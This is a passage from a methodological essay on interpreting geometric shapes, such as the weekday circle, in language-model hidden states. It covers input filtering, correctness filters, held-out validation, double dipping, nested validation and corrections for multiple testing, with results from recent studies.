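Some values can't reveal the structure an analyst is looking for. Cacioli's test numbers, for instance, could hardly have shown a circle for the last digit because nearly all of those above ten end in zero. Other values add structure. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the geometry of numbers warps between 9 and 10, where the number of digits changes. An analyst who uses only 1 to 9 will miss this warping, and one who uses 1 to 20 may mistake it for part of a smooth curve.

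Researchers also exclude values for technical reasons. Kumar and colleagues excluded any value with fewer than 30 usable problems, because small groups give unstable estimates. For sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, this removes at least 58 of the 199 possible sums, 29 at each end, since only 29 pairs add up to 28 and only 29 to 170. The shapes they report for sums therefore cover at most the range from 29 to 169.

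The wording of a prompt can change the shape completely. Besides giving the weekdays a new order, David and Fomin told Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B that the days form a hierarchy, in which one day is the parent of others. At the end of the sentence, the centroids separated by their level in the tree, and the circle disappeared. When the prompt imposed a new order, Gemma's activations still followed the calendar at the token that names the day and switched to the new order only later in the sentence. Qwen-9B largely kept the calendar order. The claim that the weekdays form a circle therefore applies to prompts that leave the ordinary calendar unchanged, at least in models large enough to follow instructions that change it.

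Most studies use prompts built from a template, which changes the concept's value and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* describes this design for concepts that vary continuously. Because little else varies, the concept dominates the principal components and its shape is easy to see. In natural text, the other content varies too, so the concept stands out less. A template can therefore make the shape look like a larger part of the model's activity than it usually is, even if it doesn't create the shape.

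### Single tokens and outliers

Many analysts keep only words that the model reads as one token, which avoids having to choose which token's activation to use. All seven weekday names are single tokens in the models that Gupta and colleagues studied, so the filter excludes none of them. In other analyses, the filter can determine the result. *Perturbation* (2026) measured how well a model's representations separate words by grammatical form, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without context, single-token words scored 0.995 and multi-token words scored 0.681. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), however, restricting the analysis to single-token words left the results much the same. An analyst has to run the analysis both with and without the filter to find out whether it matters.

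The filter can also select for certain values by accident. Kumar and colleagues kept only multiplication problems whose answer is a single token in all three of their models. That left 3,023 of 10,000 problems, most with answers of 520 or less.

Outliers can dominate a plot and hide the shape of the other activations. Language models produce some very large activations, often at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that one principal component accounted for 97% of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 3% once they left out the first position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7% after the same step, so an exclusion rule that works for one model may not work for another. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) describes plots of LLaMA's activations in which a few outliers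 squeezed almost all the other points into a small area. One text sample in the study had a single outlier among 90,068 activations.

Removing such points is reasonable if the removal rule does not depend on the concept. Removing them is riskier when there are few prompts. With seven prompts per day, including a prompt moves its day's centroid by a seventh of the distance between that prompt and the mean of the other six. An analyst who may drop at most one prompt per day can choose among 8⁷ sets of centroids, or about 2.1 million, and some of them will look rounder than the set computed from all the prompts.

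### Looking between the days

Gupta and colleagues noticed that studies of the weekday circle rarely include inputs that fall between the days, so the curve through the seven centroids is only interpolated in the gaps. If the circle is continuous, some text should produce an activation partway between two neighboring days. They searched for such text, working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B.

The first test used sentences that add a clock time to the day. If the ring ran continuously through the week, each day would fill a seventh of it, about 51°. With Monday's centroid at noon, 11 p.m. on Monday would lie about 24° from it towards Tuesday. Later times did move the activation towards the next day, and earlier times towards the previous one, but never by more than 6.30°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.

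The small shifts along the ring also seem to have no effect on how the model handles time. The model completes "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" with an hour. Moving the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push in a direction off the ring that separates late times from early ones made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. So the model represents the time of day, but not by position on the ring. For this test, the team kept 12 of 32 candidate sentences and dropped those for which the model already strongly favoured one hour. That filter is easy to defend because it uses only the model's predictions before any steering.

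A point between Monday and Tuesday could also represent "Monday or Tuesday". Gupta and colleagues wrote 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the balance between the two days across five levels. As the balance became more even, the activations moved towards the centre of the ring rather than around it. At an even split, their average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller, but the activations still pointed towards one of the two days about as precisely as before.

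Averaging would have hidden this. At an even split, some activations point towards one day and some towards the other, so their mean can fall in the gap even if hardly any of them do. The pattern held for five other ways of expressing uncertainty. It is clearest for days two or three apart, because the clusters for neighbouring days are too close to separate cleanly.

To look for anything else that might fill the gaps, the team collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in the name of a day. They fitted the plane to activations from about a third of the excerpts and plotted the rest. The gaps looked full, with activations for the same day typically 0.65 ring radii from their centroid and the centroids of neighbouring days only 0.90 radii apart. An analyst who stopped at this plot could have reported a continuous ring.

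Gupta and colleagues instead replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the average of the seven versions. The typical distance fell to 0.23 radii, which left seven separate clusters. Most of the spread had come from the preceding text, which shifted the seven days as a group.

Subtraction can remove real structure, but it is unlikely to have done so here. If some context had rotated the whole ring, the average of the seven days would have stayed at the centre, and the rotation would still have been visible. If the context had moved only one day, six sevenths of that movement would have remained. The excerpts do leave out how the model combines a day with the words after it. These models read from left to right, so the activation at "Monday" can't reflect a later word. In "Monday evening", the model could combine the day and the time only at the later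 token.

### Pushing activations into the gaps

Gupta and colleagues also tested the gaps directly. They took 140 short sentences, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", moved the activation at the day word around the ring in equal steps, and measured how much the model's output changed. When they moved the activation at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. At layer 28, close to the output, it changed more smoothly.

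They then measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects the activation at layer 28. This sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each day, stretching inwards and outwards like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier research had found that activations produced by ordinary text tend to lie where small changes have little effect. By that standard, ordinary text seems to produce activations near the seven days rather than in the gaps between them.

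The size of the effect depends heavily on the direction of the change:

| Sensitivity between days, relative to at the days | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| For changes along the ring | 3.71 times | 6.68 times | 1.34 times |
| Over all directions | 1.12 times | 1.30 times | 1.01 times |

The steps along the ring are therefore well supported, especially in the two larger models. The evidence that the gaps generally lie outside the models' natural activations is weaker, and almost absent in GPT-2 XL. The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

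The choice of prompts mattered here too. The seven day names receive 74% of the next-token probability when the model has to answer a calendar question, but only 2% in the short sentences. The higher share could by itself force the output to jump from one day to the next. The steps also appeared with calendar questions, and the seven minima remained, though weaker, when the researchers excluded the day names from the output.

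### What is left of the continuous ring

Earlier work gave two arguments for continuity. Engels and colleagues saw "very early" and "very late" move a day towards its neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations along a curve at layer 28 and saw probability pass smoothly from one day to the next.

Both observations still hold, but neither now supports a continuous ring. Words unrelated to time produce similar shifts, and moving along the ring doesn't change the predicted hour. The smooth output depends on where the steering takes place. Gupta and colleagues used the same calendar questions as Wurgaft and colleagues. The output changed in steps when they steered the day's token at layer 2, and smoothly when they steered the answer position at layer 28. Few layers remain after layer 28 to amplify or suppress a difference, so a gradual change in the activation produces a gradual change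 in the output.

The seven centroids still fall in calendar order, and changing the day within the circle's plane still changes the model's answer. Steering along the curve still has an advantage over steering in a straight line.

The weekday result may not extend to other concepts. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are discrete and so especially likely to form separate states. Colours and temperatures have real intermediate values, and *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* reports that the model's output changes smoothly as its activations move from one colour or temperature to another. The weekday results show that smooth output isn't enough to establish continuity, but an analyst can easily write prompts with intermediate colours or temperatures and see where their activations fall.

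### When the dataset sets the dimension

The mix of words in a dataset can also change a geometric measurement. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) studied intrinsic dimension. They cut Wikipedia passages so that each ended in a noun, and recorded the activation at that noun in every layer of Qwen3-8B. They built eleven datasets of 10,000 passages each, ranging from a single noun repeated in 10,000 different contexts to 10,000 different nouns.

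Their main estimator compares the distance from each point to its kth nearest neighbour with the distance to its (k/2)th. In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a given distance grows as the dth power of that distance, so doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the distance by 2^(1/d). A ratio close to one therefore means a high dimension.

The estimate depends on whether the neighbours the estimator uses come from the same noun or from different nouns. Activations for the same noun cluster together, and with n different nouns each cluster has 10,000/n points. If that number is larger than k, both neighbours can be the same noun in other contexts, and the estimate describes how a single noun's activations vary with context. If it is k/2 or smaller, both neighbours typically belong to other nouns, and the estimate describes how the nouns are arranged relative to one another.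 The shift from the first case to the second begins at n = 10,000/k, which is about 78 nouns for k = 128.

Adding nouns first lowers the estimated dimension, then raises it until it levels off. In all eight models tested, and also with a second estimator, the estimate began to rise at the number of nouns the formula predicts.

The mix of words in each sample was enough to reverse one comparison. In ordinary text, with k = 128, nouns had a higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer. But the noun sample contained more than 2,600 different words, with roughly 4 passages per word, while the preposition sample contained about 43, with roughly 230 passages per word. The noun estimate therefore mostly described differences between words, and the preposition estimate mostly described differences between contexts. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages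 per word, prepositions had the higher dimension. The matched comparison measures only how much each word varies with its context, so it doesn't show that prepositions are more complex in general.

The same arithmetic applies to weekdays. Gupta and colleagues use an average of about 7,100 web excerpts per weekday, so a method that looks at the nearest 128 neighbours would mostly compare Mondays with other Mondays and could easily miss the circle. Engels and colleagues use only 49 prompts, seven per weekday, so any method that looks at more than six neighbours must include some from other days.

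### Keeping only the correct answers

Analyzing only the problems a model solved correctly is appropriate when the question is how the model succeeds. Kumar and colleagues filtered their inputs this way for that reason, and they make no claim about the problems their models got wrong.

A correctness filter is poorly suited to studying what a model represents, because the model can represent something correctly and still answer wrongly. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave a small Gemma model three-digit additions and built a dataset in which half of its answers were wrong. In late layers, circular probes recovered the first digit of the true sum more than 90% of the time. Even if the probes were right on every question the model answered correctly, they must have been right on at least about 80% of the questions it got wrong. A correctness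 filter would have removed all of those cases.

Keeping only correct answers also changes which values remain. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Llama-3.1-8B answered every month question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of all 1,074 questions, whose sums ran up to 96. Questions with sums of 12 or less make up 6% of the full set and 17% of the correct answers. Filtering would therefore raise the share of questions that never go past December, for which ordinary addition and rotation around a circle give the same answer.

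A correctness filter can even create a circle. Mistral 7B failed all seven prompts such as "Seven days from Monday is", in which the answer is the starting day. If an analyst drops these and keeps the other 42, the centroid for the answer Monday averages over every starting day except Monday. Let e be the effect of each starting day on the activation, measured from the mean, so the seven effects sum to zero. If the effects of starting day and duration add, the six remaining starting days contribute an average of −e(Monday)/6 to the Monday centroid.

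The same holds for the other answers. If the starting days form a circle at that site, the answers will appear to form a circle one-sixth the size, in calendar order, even if the activation contains no information about the answer. Engels and colleagues avoided this by keeping all 49 prompts.

A cleaner shape among correct answers wouldn't show that the shape produces them, either. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports that training Llama further on month questions raised its accuracy to 71.9% and made its base-ten circles cleaner. But copying the cleaner circles into the original model raised that model's accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%.

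An analyst who filters by correctness can guard against these problems by also reporting the unfiltered result and the number of prompts that remain for each value after filtering. When comparing several models, it is safer to use only the prompts that all of them answer correctly, because separate filters would give each model a different dataset.

### Stating which inputs a claim covers

An analyst making a claim about a shape should state which values it covers, where the text came from and how it was worded, and which inputs were excluded, with the numbers before and after exclusion. If an exclusion depends on the model's output, the analyst should include that condition in the claim itself, for example "when the model answers correctly". The claim should cover only the parts of the shape where some input could have placed a point.

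For weekdays, such a claim might be: "In Llama-3.1-8B at layer 2, at the token that names the day, the centroids of all seven days follow calendar order around a closed loop, across 20 short third-person sentence templates with no exclusions." This claim is about the seven centroids. To claim also that the curve between them represents time, an analyst would need prompts that mention times and produce activations along the gaps between the centroids. The prompts that Gupta and colleagues tried produced activations that stayed close to the seven days.

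## What does held-out validation catch, and what does it miss?

A circle may fit 49 weekday prompts because of chance features of those prompts. Analysts usually guard against this by fitting the shape to some of the data and scoring it on the rest. How well this works depends on what they hold out and whether the held-out data influenced the choice of analysis.

### Double dipping

Double dipping means selecting part of a dataset for a test and then running the test on the same data. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed that double dipping can invalidate an analysis even when the analyst splits the data into training and test parts.

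Researchers had brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task, people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other, whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the scans to select voxels, small blocks of brain tissue, whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then split the scans, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified the task with more than 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Repeating the whole procedure with random numbers in place of the scans gave equivalent results.

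The researchers had selected some voxels because they happened to differ between conditions in the same way in the odd and even runs, so the test runs were no longer independent of the training runs. Once the researchers selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy at decoding the task also fell to chance, while accuracy at decoding the kind of object fell to about 75% but stayed significant. The original selection had therefore produced the task result and inflated a real difference between kinds of object.

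Kriegeskorte and colleagues then checked 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%), but did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong.

An equivalent mistake is easy to make in activation geometry. An analyst plots the activations for all the prompts at 32 layers, chooses layer 20 because a ring appears there, and then splits the layer-20 activations into training and test halves. The analyst has already used the test half to choose the layer. The same problem arises when the analyst chooses prompts, components or exclusions while looking at the full dataset.

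### Five things to hold out

The table orders the common kinds of held-out data from the easiest test to the hardest, but only roughly, because a new template and a new range of values test different things, and an analyst can combine them. Each split guards against a flexible choice in the analysis only if the analyst makes that choice before looking at the held-out data.

| Held out | Example | Forking path it closes | What can still pass |
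|---|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same values | Fit on some sentences about Monday, test on others | Fitting or selecting individual prompts | A circle with the days in scrambled order |
| New values | Fit without Thursday, then place Thursday | Keeping enough components to fit any order | Any arrangement in which neighbouring values are alike |
| New regions or ranges | Fit without France, or without the 18th century | Relying on close neighbours or on group membership | Membership of larger groups |
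| New templates | Fit on calendar questions, test on news text | Choosing the wording that gives the best shape | Structure that depends on features both texts share |
| New models | Repeat the fixed analysis in a separately trained model | Choosing the layer, components or shape to suit one model | Any pattern that both models learned from similar text |

### New prompts about the same seven words

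A random split of weekday prompts puts every day in both the training and test sets, so a probe only has to recognize seven words from training, regardless of their order.

For example, if a model represents the days of the week as seven equally distant clusters with little scatter, a circular probe with six components will score an R² close to 1 on new prompts for any of the 360 possible orders of the days. If the analyst instead leaves out every prompt about Thursday and fits the probe with the smallest weights that place the other six days correctly, it will put Thursday at the average of the other six targets. The seven targets add up to zero, so that average lies on the side of the circle opposite Thursday's target, one sixth of the way out from the centre. Leaving out each day in turn gives an R² of 1 − (7/6)², or −0.36, which is worse than always guessing the centre.

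Leakage between training and test data can be subtle. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) studied relations between pairs of words, such as "body" and "leg". If that pair was in the training set, the analysis kept "bodies" and "legs" out of the test set, so the probe couldn't benefit from having seen other forms of the same words.

Neighbouring positions in a sequence cause a similar problem. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave models long sequences from random processes with hidden states, then probed for the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those states. These probabilities change slowly, so a random split puts most test positions between training positions with nearly identical probabilities. The paper therefore repeated the analysis with two stricter splits, training the probe on the first fifth of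 the positions and testing it on the rest, and training it on one sequence and testing it on another.

Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² fell only slightly, from 0.986 with the random split to 0.970 and 0.976 with the other two. But for one process in Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 0.88 to 0.64 and 0.74. The random split also hid a steady decline in R² as one setting of that process increased.

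### Leaving out one value at a time

Leaving out a whole day is a fairer test of a circle, but with only seven days the result depends heavily on how the analyst fits the circle. The analyst can reverse the fit and predict each centroid from its day's place on the circle. Each coordinate of the activation then needs only three fitted numbers (a constant, a weight for the cosine and a weight for the sine), however many components the analyst keeps.

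If the circle accounts for a share s of the variation between the seven centroids, the R² from leaving out one day at a time is exactly

1 − (49/16)(1 − s).

The factor of 49/16 appears because each day pulls the fitted circle towards itself. Holding a day out removes that pull, which makes the day's error 7/4 times as large and its squared error 49/16 times as large. The score is therefore positive only if s, the share of the variation that the circle accounts for, is above 67%. Days in scrambled order have an average s of one third, which gives a score of −1.04.

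With twelve months, the factor is only 16/9. If all months were equally different from one another, the circle would account for 18% of the variation, and the score would be −0.45. If similarity faded exponentially with the time between two months, the circle could account for up to 63%, as calculated earlier, and the score could reach 0.34. Leaving out one month at a time can therefore reject an arbitrary arrangement, but smoothness alone can produce a positive score.

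*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* held out one weekday at a time, fitting each probe to the embeddings of the other six day names and testing whether it could identify the seventh. Its new probe, built from sine waves with learned frequencies, got six of the seven days right in all six models, and 11 of the 12 months. An older probe got between three and seven days right.

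Every miss was on the first item in the list, either Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the lists, the probe missed Sunday and December instead. They suspect that the probe has trouble predicting the label zero, so the misses probably reflect the probe and not the models. But the link between Sunday and Monday is what distinguishes a circle from a line. Because the probe always misses one of those two days, it provides weak evidence that the week forms a circle, though its other six answers are good evidence that the days are in order. The scores may also be slightly inflated, because they are the best that each probe design achieved on the left-out items.

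### A sphere of stars

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, tested whether models represent stars and constellations on a sphere. Their 188 objects, many more than the seven days of the week, were the 85 brightest stars, all 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters. They put each name into 25 prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to" and recorded the activation at the last token. For each object, they fitted a linear map from the top four or eight principal components to the true positions of the other 187 objects, then used it to predict the position of the held-out object.

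In six of the seven models, the predictions accounted for up to 65–85% of the variance in position, and the median error fell to between 12° and 21°, depending on the model. Random guesses would have a median error of 90°. Flexibility can't explain this result. Using eight components to fit shuffled positions for 188 objects would give an average in-sample R² of at most 8/187, or 4%, compared with 83% for five components and seven weekdays. Picking the best of several dozen layers would not raise the 4% close to 65%.

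Leaving out one object is still a fairly easy test, because its neighbours stay in the training data. If 188 objects were scattered at random over the sky, the nearest neighbour would be about 7° away on average. Some neighbours also share a name, such as Orion and the Orion Nebula. A model that encoded only each star's constellation could do quite well, because constellations typically have a radius of 10–15°. Leaving out a whole region of sky at a time would be a harder test.

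The choice of prompts is a larger concern. Berdnikov and Liokumovich started with more varied prompts and kept the types that performed better, which asked about close neighbours and clearly referred to the night sky. Holding out objects can't correct for this, because they used all the objects when choosing the prompts. With 25 generic prompts, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the top eight components contained almost no trace of the sphere. The finding therefore applies to prompts about what is near an object in the sky, and the researchers say the sphere's prominence depends on those prompts.

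They also checked whether the sphere might really be a flat map. Astronomers give positions by declination, which works like latitude, and right ascension, which works like longitude and jumps from 360° back to 0°. Two stars on either side of that jump are neighbours on a sphere but at opposite edges of a flat map. The researchers modelled the squared distances between objects in the top eight components as a weighted sum of the distances along each coordinate of the two maps. Declination is almost the same in both, so they set it aside. The sphere's remaining coordinates kept a strong weight, while right ascension had a weight of zero or below. Their evidence against the flat map comes from this comparison, not from the held-out score.

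The seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, did much worse on the held-out objects, and putting the prompts into the chat format it was trained on made the sphere even harder to find. Yet when the researchers asked it directly for coordinates, it located more than 70% of the objects they tested to within 1°. A failed held-out test therefore shows only that this map could not recover the knowledge from these activations, and the model may still have it.

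### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the best-known test on larger blocks in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave Llama-2 models the names of tens of thousands of places, people and works, then fitted linear probes to predict their coordinates or dates. On a random split, the probe for places around the world reached an R² of 0.91 in the largest model.

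They saw that testing on a random split of places could mislead. Suppose a model has one direction for "is in France", another for "is in Japan", and so on, but no information about where these countries are. A probe can learn France's average latitude and longitude from the training places, then assign them to every held-out place in France. It would score well even though the geographic information came from the probe's training data and not from the model.

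To test for this, they left out one whole block at a time. Their measure, the proximity error, is the share of all entities whose predicted position lies closer to the target's true position than the target's own prediction does. Random guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for the largest model, Llama-2-70B:

| Data | Block | Error with the block in training | Error with the block left out |
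|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for dates barely rises when centuries are left out, but most of those centuries have training centuries on both sides, so the probe only has to interpolate. The error for world places more than doubles but stays far below chance. In plots, the probe tended to put left-out countries in the right direction relative to other places but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the models themselves represent location, and add that larger groups, such as parts of a continent, could still produce this pattern. The New York result is close to chance, so there is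 little support for a map of the city in the models.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) goes further with the same data, holding out whole continents and large blocks of death years. It also compares each probe with an oracle that is given only a place's true country and predicts that country's average position. A probe that has learned more than which country a place is in should order places correctly within a country, where the oracle scores zero.

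Even a good held-out score needs a baseline, because the input text alone may be enough to predict the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates from spelling alone, using counts of two- to four-character sequences in each name. On the original test places, spelling reached an R² of 0.61 for the world, 0.46 for the United States and 0.33 for New York City. The activations of Llama-2-70B scored clearly higher for the world (0.91) and the United States (0.86), but not for New York City (0.36), where many names contain a borough or a street number. The activations of the smaller Llama-2-7B scored 0.22 for New York City, below spelling.

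### New wording

Testing on new wording can reveal that a probe has learned the template. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* compared number probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts with probes trained on ordinary text from recipes, algebra word problems and other sources. Each probe did well on numbers absent from its training data when the kind of text stayed the same, but only the probe trained on ordinary text also worked on the other kind. A researcher who used only arithmetic templates would have had a good held-out score and missed the probe's failure on ordinary text.

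Testing a probe on new wording can also strengthen a claim. Garg re-examined probes by Marks and Tegmark that separate true statements from false ones. Wording alone predicted with 97–99% accuracy whether a statement comparing two numbers was true, so the probes' success within those datasets was weak evidence that they detected truth. But the probes trained on these comparisons reached 97% on statements about Spanish-to-English translations, while a classifier that used only wording fell to 49%, so cues in the wording can't explain the probes' success on the translations.

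The analyst must also choose the layer without seeing the new text. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) measured how much worse medical probes perform on other styles of writing than on textbook prose, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average gap was 0.160 when the layer was chosen using only textbook prose, but choosing it using all the styles halved the apparent gap to 0.080.

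### Nested validation

An analyst who wants to choose the layer, the number of components and the shape from the data can do so with nested validation, which makes those choices inside the training part. For the months, the procedure would be:

1. Set one month aside.
2. Among the other eleven, leave out each month in turn and try every combination of layer, components and shape. Choose the combination that best predicts the left-out months.
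3. Refit that combination to all eleven months and predict the month set aside in step 1.
4. Repeat for each of the twelve months and average the twelve errors.

With ten layers, three numbers of components and two shapes, this takes 12 × 11 × 60 fits plus 12 final ones, or 7,932. Each is a small regression on saved activations, so the total computation is small. To compare shapes fairly, the analyst should measure the error in predicting activations, because errors in the coordinates of a line and a circle have different scales. Weekdays are harder because Step 2 leaves only five of them for fitting, and a circular probe with four components would fit those five exactly in any order.

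Choosing the best layer on the same prompts used to report its accuracy inflates that accuracy. Suppose ten layers contain no information about a yes-or-no label, and an analyst tests a probe at each layer on the same 20 prompts. Each probe gets 10 right on average. If the probes' errors are independent, the best probe gets 13.4 right on average, or 67%, and has a 19% chance of getting at least 15. For a layer fixed in advance, 15 right would have a p-value of about 0.02. If the analyst instead chooses the layer on different prompts, its probe gets 10 of these 20 right on average, which is chance accuracy.

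In published work the inflation is often much smaller, because neighbouring layers are alike and the test sets are larger. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tried twelve layers per model and found that reporting the peak layer raised accuracy by only 0.001 to 0.019 on average, depending on the task. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared choosing the number of dimensions in an inner loop with ordinary cross-validation using a fixed number. The ordinary method scored 0.005 higher in one model and 0.026 lower in another, both within the variation between folds. The inflation can still be large when samples are small or signals are weak. In the brain-scan comparison described earlier, choosing the layer on separate subjects removed almost all of the smallest model's score.

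Nested validation scores the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, so different splits can select different layers. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the procedure on 50 splits of 444 programming tasks. It selected layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and other layers in the remaining 21. The probe's score is sound, but these results don't justify a claim that layer 30 is special.

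The inner loop can't correct for choices the analyst made before it began. Even if the researchers in the sky study had chosen the layer inside the inner loop, they would still have selected the prompts using every object.

### How a test set wears out

A test set is fully independent only the first time it is used. If an analyst gets a poor score on it, changes the number of components and tries again, they have used the test data to choose the analysis.

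*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst who used held-out data both to choose attributes and to test a classifier. The simulation generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. The analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those with a similar correlation in the held-out data, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Because the labels were random, no classifier could truly do better than 50%, but this one scored over 63% on the held-out examples. Each attribute was slightly predictive of the held-out labels by chance, and combining 500 of them produced a much larger effect. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have chosen the attributes and tested the classifier on the same data.

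Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a statistic computed on the training data. If the held-out value is close, within about 0.04 in their simulation, the program returns the training value, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If the two values differ by more, it returns the held-out value with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold for how close the values must be. In the simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

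In theory, the reusable holdout greatly increases the number of questions an analyst can safely answer with one dataset. According to *The Generic Holdout*, when each question depends on earlier answers, that number grows in proportion to the dataset's size n without the reusable holdout, and in proportion to n² with it. But the guarantee covers averages over many independently drawn examples. An analyst could use it for a probe's accuracy on thousands of place names, but not for the arrangement of seven weekdays, because there is no large sample of days to average over.

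Fresh data are the simpler remedy. They are hard to collect in most sciences, but a language model can process thousands of new prompts in minutes. But there are only seven weekdays, so an analyst who has already looked at all of them needs another cyclic concept or another model. The analyst also has to avoid examining that model until the analysis is final.

### Shape and use

A high held-out score isn't enough to identify a shape, because one shape can contain several others. For instance, if a network represents numbers along a helix, a linear probe and a circular probe would both score well on held-out data.

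Gurnee and Tegmark showed that a straight line predicts the release year of held-out songs, films and books. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, reanalyzed their data with a method that learns which functions of the year the activations predict best. He fitted it to half of the works and tested it on the rest. The best-predicted function was almost exactly the year itself, but several others also had a positive R² on the test half, and together they trace a curve that bends through several dimensions. The line passed its held-out test because it captures one dimension of that curve. To choose between shapes, an analyst has to compare them on the same held-out data with a score that, unlike raw stress, doesn't favour one of them.

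Success on left-out days is also no evidence about the gaps between days, where Gupta and colleagues found that ordinary text rarely produces activations.

A model may not use a shape even if the shape is repeatable. The weekday circle appears repeatedly at the token that names the day, but Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar arithmetic in base ten. In the sky study, several models gave coordinates accurate to within 1° for most of the stars and other non-constellation objects, while their spheres were off by 12° or more, so those answers must draw on something more precise than the sphere.

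Modell tested separately whether the model uses the release date encoded in its activations. He moved the activation at the end of a work's title along the curve and measured how often Llama-2-7B then gave a release year within two years of the target. This had modest success at best, at layers 8 and 14, and no effect from layer 20 onwards. The probe's held-out scores rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off, so the release date is still about as easy to read from the title's activation in the last twelve layers, even though moving that activation no longer changes the answer.

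## How should significance be corrected for the number of places searched?

An analyst who looks for a weekday circle at 32 layers has 32 chances to find one by luck. Held-out data can remove that advantage, but with only seven weekdays there is very little to hold out. The analyst can instead test on all the data and require stronger evidence the more places they search.

### Three corrections on the same five layers

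In statistics, a family is the set of tests behind a claim. The family-wise error rate is the probability that the family contains at least one false positive. The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the results an analyst declares significant.

An analyst who asks whether any layer contains a circle should control the family-wise error rate, because one false positive is enough to give the wrong answer. If the question is instead which layers contain one, the false discovery rate may be a better choice, since a list of 20 layers is still useful if one of them is wrong. If no layer contains a circle, every positive is false and the two rates are equal.

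Suppose an analyst tests for a circle of months at five layers. The table lists the p-values from smallest to largest, with the threshold that each correction sets for an error rate of 5%.

| Layer | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 20 | 0.032 | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
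| 4 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant layers | | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With five tests, each has at most a 1% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one can't exceed 5%.

Holm's correction gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer significant layers. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold, which here is layer 20's.

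The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate. It compares the kth smallest p-value with k × 0.05/5, finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this threshold, and declares the k smallest p-values significant. Layer 20's p-value is above its own threshold, but the procedure still declares it significant because layer 8 has a larger p-value that meets its threshold.

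Bonferroni's guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another, but *Overview of frequent pattern mining* notes that it tends to be too strict when p-values are strongly correlated, as they are for neighbouring layers. Holm's method has the same guarantee and the same drawback. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee covers independent tests and many kinds of positive correlation, which one would expect between layers.

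### How often luck produces a calendar

The chance that a plane shows calendar order by luck is 1 in 360. With Monday fixed at the top, the other six days can follow clockwise in 6! = 720 ways, but this counts each circular order twice, once for each mirror image.

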